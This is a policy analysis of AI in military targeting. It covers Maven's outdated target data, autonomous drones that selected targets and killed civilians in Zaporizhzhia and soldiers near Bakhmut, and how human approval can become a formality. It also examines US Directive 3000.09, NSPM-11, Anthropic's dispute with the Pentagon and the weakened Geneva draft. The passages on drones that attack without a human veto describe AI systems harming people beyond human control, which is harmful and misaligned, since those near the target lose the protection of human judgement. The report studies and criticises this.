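CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员* (2026), a Chinese state television report on the American coverage, gives the most useful details. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent target information. Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

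If this account is right, the staff and the company each thought that checking the data was somebody else's job. Everyone who approved the target may have relied on the same old entry, and they lacked the independent evidence in the 2019 record. A rule requiring software to display the date of the newest image, and to block approval if that image was more than a year old, would have prompted the staff to ask whether the site was still military. It would also have slowed attacks on many sites that were still military, such as bunkers that nobody had reason to photograph again.

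The review's conclusions are still known only second-hand. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but that a separate intelligence review was delayed. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders cannot tell how many people approved the target or what each saw.

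### Drones that hold or choose a target

A small attack drone normally depends on a radio link, which lets the pilot watch its video, steer it and decide what to hit. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this link a "tether" and the critical weakness of today's drones, because jamming, hills, distance or the curve of the Earth can cut it.

Jamming works best near the target, where the pilot most needs control. In open air, a signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 500 metres from it, the jammer is 20 times closer, so its signal at the drone is 400 times as strong as the pilot's.

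Final-approach guidance deals with this by removing the need for the link in the last part of the flight. The pilot flies towards the target and selects it on the video. The drone's computer then follows that object from one image to the next and steers towards it, even if the link fails. A person has still chosen the particular object, but if the drone is 250 metres away when the pilot selects it and flies at 25 metres a second, it takes ten seconds to hit. In that time, a soldier could surrender or the software could shift its aim to something nearby, and the pilot might be unable to intervene.

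A more autonomous drone, or a loitering munition that circles while it searches, needs no link at all. The table compares the arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the person chooses | Last chance to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot steers until impact | A particular object | Just before impact, if the link holds |
| Drone holds a target for the final approach | A particular object | When the link fails |
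| Drone flies to a place and picks an object there | A place and a type of object | Launch |
| Drone attacks whatever it finds in an area | An area | Launch |

Autonomy also changes what happens when communications fail. An ordinary drone usually crashes or drifts off course when it is jammed, so the people near its target are likely to survive. Nobody designed this as a safeguard, but it makes the drone default-safe in one respect. A drone that can finish the attack by itself loses that protection.

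Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which relays a New York Times investigation, reports that until recently Russia and Ukraine used machine vision on a large scale only for the final approach, after a pilot had picked the target. CSIS is inconsistent about how much further their drones have gone. It states that no country has fielded drones that do everything themselves and that Russia's V2U comes closest, but it later states that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems".

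### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

In the clearest reported case of a drone choosing its own target, a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Ukrainian officials and experts believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the station and select the final target itself. Its developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks.

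The evidence for autonomy is substantial. According to Meduza, the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the roughly six drones in the group transmitted a radio signal. Investigators found a small Nvidia computer inside. It held unencrypted images of the terrain, as well as code that indicated which objects the drone should attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the part was its own. However, the photographs in the New York Times showed other drones from the attacks, not the one that killed the three people. The account of the code also comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons.

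The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that the drone never reached the tanks because it failed to get around a building near the station and exploded there. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

It is less clear that a human veto would have saved them. The operator had already sent the drone to a petrol station in a city, and a pilot with the same orders would probably have continued. A skilled pilot might even have hit the propane tanks and killed more people. The drone's autonomy did, however, let the attackers send a group of drones into a city without keeping a radio link to any of them.

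Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described a 2024 test of autonomous drones in New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). According to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, ten small drones flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut with no link to their operators. People who later flew other drones over the area found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy's description of the drones' rule, "Everything it sees will be killed," and notes that the company has not repeated the trial. Kokhanovskyy's statements are the only evidence, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the test as unconfirmed.

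### Limits that replace a veto

If a drone has no link to an operator, activating it is the last step in enabling an attack. Whoever launches it must decide then about people and vehicles that have not yet arrived. Boulanin and colleagues' limits on area, duration and target type therefore have to replace the judgement a pilot would otherwise make later.

Suppose that a civilian vehicle enters the drone's search area once every two hours on average, at random times (this and the following figures are invented). The chance that at least one enters during a flight of t minutes is:

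P = 1 − e^(−t/120)

This chance is 8 per cent for a ten-minute flight and 39 per cent for an hour-long one. Doubling the area's radius quadruples its size and, if traffic rises in proportion, raises the ten-minute chance from 8 to 28 per cent. Someone who has just watched the road through another drone's camera can launch a ten-minute flight with some confidence, but what they saw is almost useless an hour later.

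Limiting the types of target reduces the danger further. If the software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 20 for a military one, a force that launches 1,000 ten-minute flights over such areas should expect to attack about four civilian vehicles. Launches on this scale may soon be realistic. *Ukraine planned 1,000 AI-guided drones a night to shut Moscow airports* (Thomas, 2026) relays a report in The Atlantic about such a plan, although a Ukrainian presidential official denied that the project existed.

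Each limit also has a weakness. An area limit depends on navigation, and a drone that has lost GPS may misjudge where it is. A time limit needs a safe way to end the flight, because a drone that lands with a live warhead endangers whoever finds it. Some of the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia failed to explode and stayed largely intact. A type limit protects civilians only if the chosen type is military, and propane tanks at a petrol station are not. The drones in Kokhanovskyy's test apparently had no type limit, so a medic or a surrendering soldier in the area would have had no protection.

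### What supporters and critics argue

For American commanders, the main benefit of targeting software is speed. Cooper said that AI tools do in seconds work that once took hours or days, letting leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". If US forces destroy a missile launcher before it fires, the people it was aimed at are safer. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Nine months into the war, Iran was still attacking American forces and shipping. This weakens the claim that faster targeting wins wars, though it can still protect people from a particular launcher.

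Supporters of autonomous drones emphasize protecting the lives of their own side's troops. CSIS points to the rescue of two American airmen shot down over Iran in April 2026, which took 155 aircraft and hundreds of people. It also says that each small attack drone in Ukraine involves three to six people, so a force short of soldiers would gain a great deal if one person could launch several drones and withdraw.

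The case for drones that choose their own targets is probably strongest in defence against mass attack. By CSIS's count, Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones at Ukrainian cities in October 2025, or about 170 a day. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet that supports the war effort, reports success rates as high as 95 per cent for interceptor drones with AI assistance. Interceptors target other drones, which have nobody aboard, so a limit on target types can protect most people as long as it also excludes crewed aircraft. Ukraine's defence ministry still requires a person to verify the target in the final stages.

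Some experts argue that AI weapons are safer than human soldiers, while the International Committee of the Red Cross strongly opposes using them without human involvement, according to El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026). There is little field evidence on precision. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early AI-assisted targeting in Somalia reduced civilian harm, and reported that harm increased after it was introduced. The software may not have caused that increase, because the number of strikes, the commanders' rules and the fighting itself can all change at the same time.

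Critics of targeting software worry most about the quality of human approval. Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House, quoted by Klare, fears that approval could become "a mere formality". *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to ensure control. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, went further in UNITED24 Media and called the human in the loop "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under pressure to defer to the machine. Hoskins says that an operator who disagrees and turns out to be right changes nothing, but a correct refusal can save everyone in a building. Because nobody sees the strike that did not happen, the operator may be blamed for the delay and get no credit for the lives saved.

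Armies may abandon even a rule that keeps people in control during a long war. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will remove people from targeting completely. Jamming gives each side a reason to do this, whatever its leaders prefer, because a drone that waits for permission is useless if the permission cannot reach it. Both armies also fly drones that keep the link through a thin trailing optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect, but the fibre can snag or break and limits the drone's range.

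### Telling approval from a formality

To show that its officers exercise judgement, an army might publish how many proposed targets they reject. That would be better than nothing, but the number can be misleading. In this invented example, software proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and two teams each reject 100.

| | Careful team | Team that rejects at random |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets rejected | 80 | 10 |
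| Wrong targets approved | 20 | 90 |
| Correct targets rejected | 20 | 90 |

Both teams have a rejection rate of 10 per cent, but one lets through more than four times as many wrong targets. To tell the teams apart, somebody must recheck a random sample of both approved and rejected proposals against sources that the original team did not use. Checking only the rejected proposals would miss the wrong targets that were approved, and those are the errors that kill people.

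The software's logs could supply much of the remaining evidence by recording how long an officer had each file open, which images and reports the officer looked at, and how old those were. A median viewing time of 20 seconds would be strong evidence that the review was a formality, because nobody can weigh conflicting intelligence that quickly. A median of 20 minutes would be weaker evidence of a careful review, since an officer can leave a file open without reading it. The false-label test suggested for simulators would also work here, with an interlock to keep the false targets from reaching a weapon.

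No one can approve a strike after launch if the drone has no link, so there is no later approval to audit. The useful records are the limits set before launch, what the person launching the drone knew about the area and when they last saw it, and what the drone hit. The last of these is hard to collect when the drone reports nothing back. In Kokhanovskyy's account, people had to send other drones to find out what the first ones had hit.

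Hudson argues that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. A pause would be dangerous in the middle of a missile attack, but an audit could take place while the fighting continues, and an army could publish its error rates without naming a target. An audit of the Minab strike could begin by checking whether anyone who approved it had opened an image of the site from 2018 or later.

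## US Directive 3000.09 and the United Nations draft text

The US Department of Defense has had rules for weapons that choose their own targets since 2012. In September 2026, after three years of talks in Geneva, a group of governments agreed on elements for an international instrument on these weapons. The two texts are the most developed official statements of what people must be able to do before and during an attack with such weapons. The US rules bind only US forces and can be rewritten by the Pentagon, and the Geneva elements do not yet bind anyone.

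In June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update US Directive 3000.09. 谭 (2026) reported in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, an article for China's state news agency Xinhua, that the US government had not published a new version by late September. The latest public text was then still the revision of 25 January 2023.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The central clause of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people in charge of them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The clause covers only what the weapon makes possible, so a weapon can meet the requirement even if its crew approves every target without looking.

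Other clauses require anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise judgement, and must review that training periodically so that operators and commanders understand the limits of a system's autonomy. Commanders in the field must use each weapon in a way that fits its design, its testing and its crews' training. These clauses require much more than the old rule for missile defence, which called for an "affirmative human decision" and which, in Hawley's view, the Army could meet by having somebody at the console.

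The clauses resemble the conditions that Horowitz and Scharre proposed in 2015, which is unsurprising because Scharre had led the Pentagon working group that drafted the original directive. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) describes the 2023 revision as the directive's first major update.

The directive does not define "appropriate", and American officials want it that way. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) explains their view that the right amount of judgement varies with the weapon, the mission and even the function within a single weapon. A defence against drones under heavy attack may need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition over a city. The invented example of the ship's gun supports this view, because precautions that were adequate in open ocean failed in a busy strait. But the directive sets no minimum, and the department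 that wants a weapon also decides how much judgement is appropriate for it.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks, and found that it had not radically changed the 2012 policy. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) reported that the directive had grown from 15 pages to 24 and still did not prohibit developing or deploying autonomous weapons.

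### Weapons that skip the senior review

The directive requires a review of autonomous weapons rather than banning them. Three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces use it. They check, among other things, that the weapon keeps to limits of time and area, that its design accounts for risks to people and objects other than the target, and that lawyers have examined it. Before the second approval, tests must also have shown that commanders and operators can exercise judgement when using it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the whole review in cases of "urgent military need".

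Four kinds of weapon do not need it:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles, ships or aircraft, or installations with people in them, by attacking objects such as incoming missiles. The attack must be too urgent or too large to handle otherwise.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way.
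- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jamming.

These weapons still have to meet the directive's rules on design, testing and training, but they go through the ordinary procurement process. The second exemption fits Phalanx and, in most uses, Patriot. One argument for it is that such weapons mostly fire at objects with nobody aboard, and the crews they protect may have only seconds to respond. But Patriot had killed three friendly airmen nine years before the Pentagon first issued the directive, so the exemption covers a weapon with a known history of the errors the review is meant to find.

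The definitions also determine which drones need the review. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not. A drone that keeps tracking one truck its pilot has selected is therefore exempt from the review, while a drone that searches a valley for any truck of that model needs it.

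It is less clear whether the directive covers target-list software. The directive applies only to weapon systems, and Maven proposes targets but does not fire anything. If Maven is therefore not a weapon system, the department could approve thousands of strikes from a computer-generated list without the directive applying to the list, although it would apply to some of the weapons used.

### Clauses that work as safe defaults

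A weapon covered by the directive must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before it continues. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a valley for one hour. At the end of the hour, the drone must stop or get an operator's input. This is a safe default, but it applies only when the drone reaches a limit, so during the hour the drone can attack without anyone acting.

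Directive 3000.09 has no separate rule for a weapon that loses contact with its operator. It lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure, and requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. More specific duties follow from the other clauses. A drone that reaches its time limit and cannot ask for input must stop. A semi-autonomous drone that loses its link may continue towards the target its pilot selected, but if its designers intend it to choose a new one, it counts as autonomous and needs the senior review. If the commander authorised an hour's search without any link, the drone may still search for the full hour after losing contact.

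The department also defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job, not as reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". Nuclear engineers face the same conflict in the always/never rule, but they have numerical limits for the "never" half, and the directive gives none.

The controls and displays must be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by showing which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself. They must also give clear feedback on the system's status, and there must be clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions.

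The first of these requirements is the directive's best protection against mode errors. The Taiwanese console in 2016 did label its missile as live, but the label showed only the missile's current state, and the petty officer needed to know what the next key press would do. The requirement protects less against mistaken targets. On the Vincennes, a perfect display of the weapons' status would have shown the captain only that the missiles were ready, which he already knew.

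The directive does not require a weapon to start in a safe state or to have separate controls for preparing and firing. An armed force could write a clear activation procedure in which one step does both. The testing rules come closer to addressing this problem. They treat a system as having several operating states and require further tests of any new or revised state. If engineers change how the system can move between states, it may need a full new round of operational tests. Testers who tried each transition separately, with and without a target on the screen, would have a good chance of finding one that unexpectedly fires a weapon.

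### The 2026 memorandum and the dispute with Anthropic

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* (NSPM-11) orders the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defence secretary, to issue an updated directive and review it every year because AI is changing so quickly. One stated purpose is that any AI the armed forces adopt should "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the memorandum also rescinds President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024.

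An annual review could improve the rules, since the 2023 text was more than three years old when the order came and drones had changed a great deal since it was written. It could also weaken them, because any clause that obstructs a programme will come up for revision within a year. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for a limited update to the definitions, on the grounds that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Congress may also pass a statute, which the Pentagon could not rewrite by itself. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a step towards legislation in July.

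Part of the memorandum seems to be a response to a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic wanted its contract to include added restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to the Lieber Institute, the Pentagon rejected them and insisted on access for "any lawful use". It then reached an agreement with OpenAI that referred to existing policy requirements for human control. NSPM-11 later required agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Nguyen and Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, say the rule targets companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology, and that many people see it as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic.

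The Pentagon has a serious argument that if every supplier sets its own limits, a commander may discover during an attack that one component will not perform a task that the others will. Nguyen and Horowitz note that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command, not with outside regulators. A company that cannot see secret intelligence is also badly placed to judge a particular strike.

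"Any lawful use" is still a broad permission, because the directive does not ban fully autonomous weapons. A model supplied on those terms could help to run one if the weapon passed the review, had an exemption or received a waiver. A contract that refers to existing policy adds protection only while that policy lasts, and the customer writes the policy. So although OpenAI's terms mention human control, it matters more whether they refer to the 2023 directive as it stood or to whatever version is in force. Anthropic's restrictions would have stayed the same until both sides agreed to change them.

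### How the Geneva text changed

The United Nations talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, an expert group chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch met for 30 days in all, working from a "rolling text" that the chair kept revising. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists two rolling texts, two draft reports and a final report between December 2025 and September 2026.

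The United Nations draft text covers weapons based on what they can do. According to an automatic UN transcript of 4 September, the chair explained that a weapon's intended purpose and main function do not matter, and that the group had considered proposals worded in those terms but not adopted them. A state therefore cannot exclude a weapon by saying that the weapon usually waits for approval. The chair also explained that a weapon is covered if it picks objects from a class of targets itself, but not if the people planning the attack have picked out a particular group, such as one formation. The US directive makes almost the same distinction.

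The December draft of the *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025) used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the chair had moved the phrase from the section on existing law to the one on duties specific to autonomous weapons. The move helped states that regard human control as an additional duty, but gave states that think existing law is enough another reason to resist.

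By the summer the requirement was in paragraph 36 of a draft report. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, lists its main measures:

- A "responsible chain of command" oversees the weapon, so that a person can assess whether its use is lawful and ethical.
- Users restrict the scale of the operation, the types of target, the time, the area and the number of engagements.
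- Only a person can change the weapon's target and mission parameters.
- People can deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

Other paragraphs supported these measures. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) cites a ban on using an autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires. It also cites requirements for realistic testing and for weapons that are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

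Negotiators then changed the text on the last day, so this list describes the draft and may not match the adopted report. 谭, relaying a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards removed: the words requiring weapons to operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, a reference to ethics, and a requirement that people review military targets identified by AI before a strike. The changes were made in a closed meeting, with the UN's cameras off and campaigners absent. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) gives the same account of the deleted target review.

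The Post's account rests on three unnamed people and documents its reporters saw. Austria's delegate had already made a similar complaint in public in the week after the group adopted the report. According to a transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the delegate complained of deleted paragraphs and of fundamental changes that a few delegations brought "at last minute". At the same meeting, the chair called the result a compromise in which every delegation had made hard concessions.

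The word order in the main requirement also seems to have changed. According to the Lieber Institute, the United States rejected the phrase "human control" in March and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". On 1 September, Human Rights Watch urged states to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The chair's summary of the adopted report used "control and human judgment". A government could read that as allowing control through software limits alone, as long as a person exercises some judgement. Before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that the words create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

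The chair also said that the measures for reducing risk depend on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. This is weaker than requiring reliability, because a crew may understand that its radar produces false tracks whenever two batteries stand close together and still have to use it in combat.

The table compares the 2023 directive (middle column) with the Geneva draft as it stood before the final day (last column).

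| Subject | Directive 3000.09 | Geneva draft |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Any weapon capable of choosing and attacking targets by itself |
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Human judgement and control |
| Limits on an attack | Time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intend | Target type, time, area, scale and number of engagements |
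| If the limits fail | End the engagement or ask an operator | No use if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects |
| Switching off | Clear procedures to activate and deactivate | Ability to deactivate or neutralise |
| Displays | Show what the operator must do and what the system will do | Systems must be explainable |
| Prior approval | Senior review, with four exemptions and a waiver | Each state reviews the weapon's legality |

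The directive gives more detail than the draft on what a crew sees and does, but less on the limits that people set in advance. Unlike the directive, the draft has no waiver, but it also has no organisation behind it that can refuse to buy a weapon.

### The November conference

The member states met in November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. The legal news service JURIST reported that on 21 November they failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, they gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. They will decide only after the drafting is done whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, and the Swiss foreign ministry called this a "significant step forward".

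The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Three months earlier, in August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, including 66 members of the convention. The two counts are not directly comparable, because being open to talks is a looser test than being ready to start from a given text. Still, a large group of governments wanted more than the conference could deliver.

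The United States favours voluntary norms. Its delegates argue that the law of war already requires human judgement in telling fighters from civilians, weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and taking precautions. They add that a fixed standard would handicap forces whose enemies accept no such limits, and that commanders and operators remain accountable in any case. The handicap argument is weaker against a treaty than against a national rule, since a treaty would bind every rival that joined. But compliance would be very hard to verify, because a software update that no inspector sees could remove the requirement for a pilot's approval from a drone.

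The draft included "context-appropriate" so that the standard could vary, which weakens the objection to a fixed threshold. The American delegation also rejected the word "control". The Lieber Institute's commentators, who are fairly sympathetic to the American position, warn that a flexible standard can become a formality when officers face large numbers of targets, and they cite the reports about Lavender.

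**Russia** also holds that existing law is enough. Its delegate told the September meeting that there were no convincing arguments for preventive restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. The delegate called human control important for complying with the law, but said states should choose its forms and methods themselves. Under that approach, a government could program a drone before launch, send it to a petrol station without a link to an operator, and describe the programming as human control.

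In a short statement, **China's** delegate welcomed the report, supported developing rules for new technologies within the convention, and asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate reached by consensus. China therefore supports further rule-making in principle but keeps the power to block any rule it dislikes. The delegate did not say how much control people should have.

**The ICRC** wants a binding treaty and was willing to start from the July draft, but it considered two additions indispensable. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers, and it fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them. The second would restrict autonomous attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships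 and missiles. By contrast, a civilian bus may be a lawful target in the morning when it carries soldiers, but not in the afternoon when it carries schoolchildren. Earlier drafts contained this restriction, but negotiators removed it. It would have ruled out autonomous attacks on the propane tanks that the drone in Zaporizhzhia had reportedly learned to recognise, since a petrol station is not military by nature.

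The treaty's supporters included seven states: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Most of the governments at the conference held that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated decisions about targets. The expert group's chair told Reuters in March, in a report carried by ThePrint, that some states see a gap in accountability because the law places duties on states and individuals, not on machines. Austria also argued that many differing national interpretations could undermine the law, and that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing.

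European governments disagreed about how fast to move. In September 2025, France, Germany and 37 other states had declared that an earlier version of the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to the Lieber Institute. The United Kingdom did not join them. In September 2026, its delegate stressed the importance of preserving consensus and using legal, military and technical expertise.

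Supporters could leave the convention and write a separate treaty, as other governments did for landmines in the 1990s. Russia has called talks in other forums counterproductive. A separate treaty would avoid the veto and could include the ICRC's proposed bans, but it would probably not bind the United States or Russia. Staying in the convention keeps both countries in the negotiations, but lets them cut the text as late as the last evening.

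### Would either text have changed the Patriot arrangement?

In March 2003, US commanders left Patriot batteries in automatic mode for ballistic missiles and put the launchers in standby. Neither Directive 3000.09, first issued nine years later, nor the United Nations draft text would have forbidden this, but both contain clauses that might have changed what the commanders did.

The directive would have covered Patriot as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Patriot would probably have been exempt from senior review because it defended installations against urgent attacks. A battery guarding troops near the front fits that exemption less well, and the directive requires commanders to get approval before they use a weapon outside its exemption. But during a war the Deputy Secretary could have waived the review. The rule on testing new operating states might not have applied either, because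 standby, ready and automatic mode already existed and commanders had only combined them in a new way.

The requirement that displays show what the system will do next is much more relevant. By Hawley's account, the tactical director did not expect the order to ready the launchers to fire a missile. A display that met the requirement would have shown that the computer would act next. But the requirement covers "operators", which the directive defines as people who operate a platform or weapon system. The director sat at battalion headquarters and gave orders to the people at the consoles. A contractor could have met the requirement with a clear display in each battery's van and no warning at headquarters.

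The training clauses do not have that gap, since they mention commanders as well as operators. Field commanders must also use a weapon in keeping with its crews' training, but that training had not covered the standby arrangement. If applied seriously, that clause would have required somebody to brief the crews before the arrangement took effect.

The clause on ending engagements might have helped even after the launch. According to Hawley, the interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on Nathan White's jet. If the commanders' limits had included "ballistic missiles only", the clause, read strictly, would have required the interceptor to abandon the attack when it found something else. This rule would also let some real missiles through, because a seeker with only a second or two to identify a target will sometimes fail to recognise a real one.

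The Geneva draft would also have covered Patriot in any mode, because the system could choose and attack targets by itself. But the draft's prohibitions rest on the law of war, which mainly protects civilians and people who can no longer fight. White was neither, and that law barely addresses firing on one's own side by mistake. The directive covers such mistakes more directly by defining an unintended engagement as force against anyone or anything that commanders or operators did not intend to attack, including a friendly pilot.

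Most of the draft's measures were already in place in 2003. A chain of command oversaw the batteries, people set the mode, and crews could switch the weapon off. The requirement to limit the area might have helped if commanders had met it by setting up protected corridors for returning aircraft, which the Defense Science Board later recommended.

The table applies the most relevant requirements to the two accounts of 2 April, first Hawley's and then Central Command's. The verdicts are inferences from the clauses.

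| Requirement | If the director meant only to prepare | If the command centre meant to fire |
|---|---|---|
| Directive: displays show what the system will do next | Could have prevented the launch, if headquarters had the display | No difference |
| Directive: commanders understand the system's limits | Could have prevented the launch | Might have raised doubts about the track |
| Directive: end an engagement outside its limits | Might have stopped the missile in flight | Might have stopped the missile in flight |
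| Draft: limits on area | A corridor might have cast doubt on the track | The same |
| Draft: ability to deactivate | No difference, because crews already had it | No difference |
| Cut from the draft: people review targets that AI identifies | Would have required a separate decision about the target | Little difference, because people had already looked at it |
| Cut from the draft: predictable and reliable operation | Might have forced engineers to deal with false tracks | The same |

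The provisions in the last two rows would have mattered most to Patriot, and American and Russian diplomats reportedly removed them along with other parts of the draft. A review of each target would have worked much like the separate fire command that Patriot lacked, provided that states accepted Patriot's older software as AI. Missile defence crews would have strongly resisted this requirement, because a missile may arrive before they can finish the review. States could have made an exception for uncrewed targets, but it would also have applied to false tracks, which look like uncrewed targets.

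An army may not act on such clauses even when they are in force. In 2017, more than four years after the directive was issued, Hawley wrote that Patriot training was still too short and that crews in tests were still repeating the errors of 2003.
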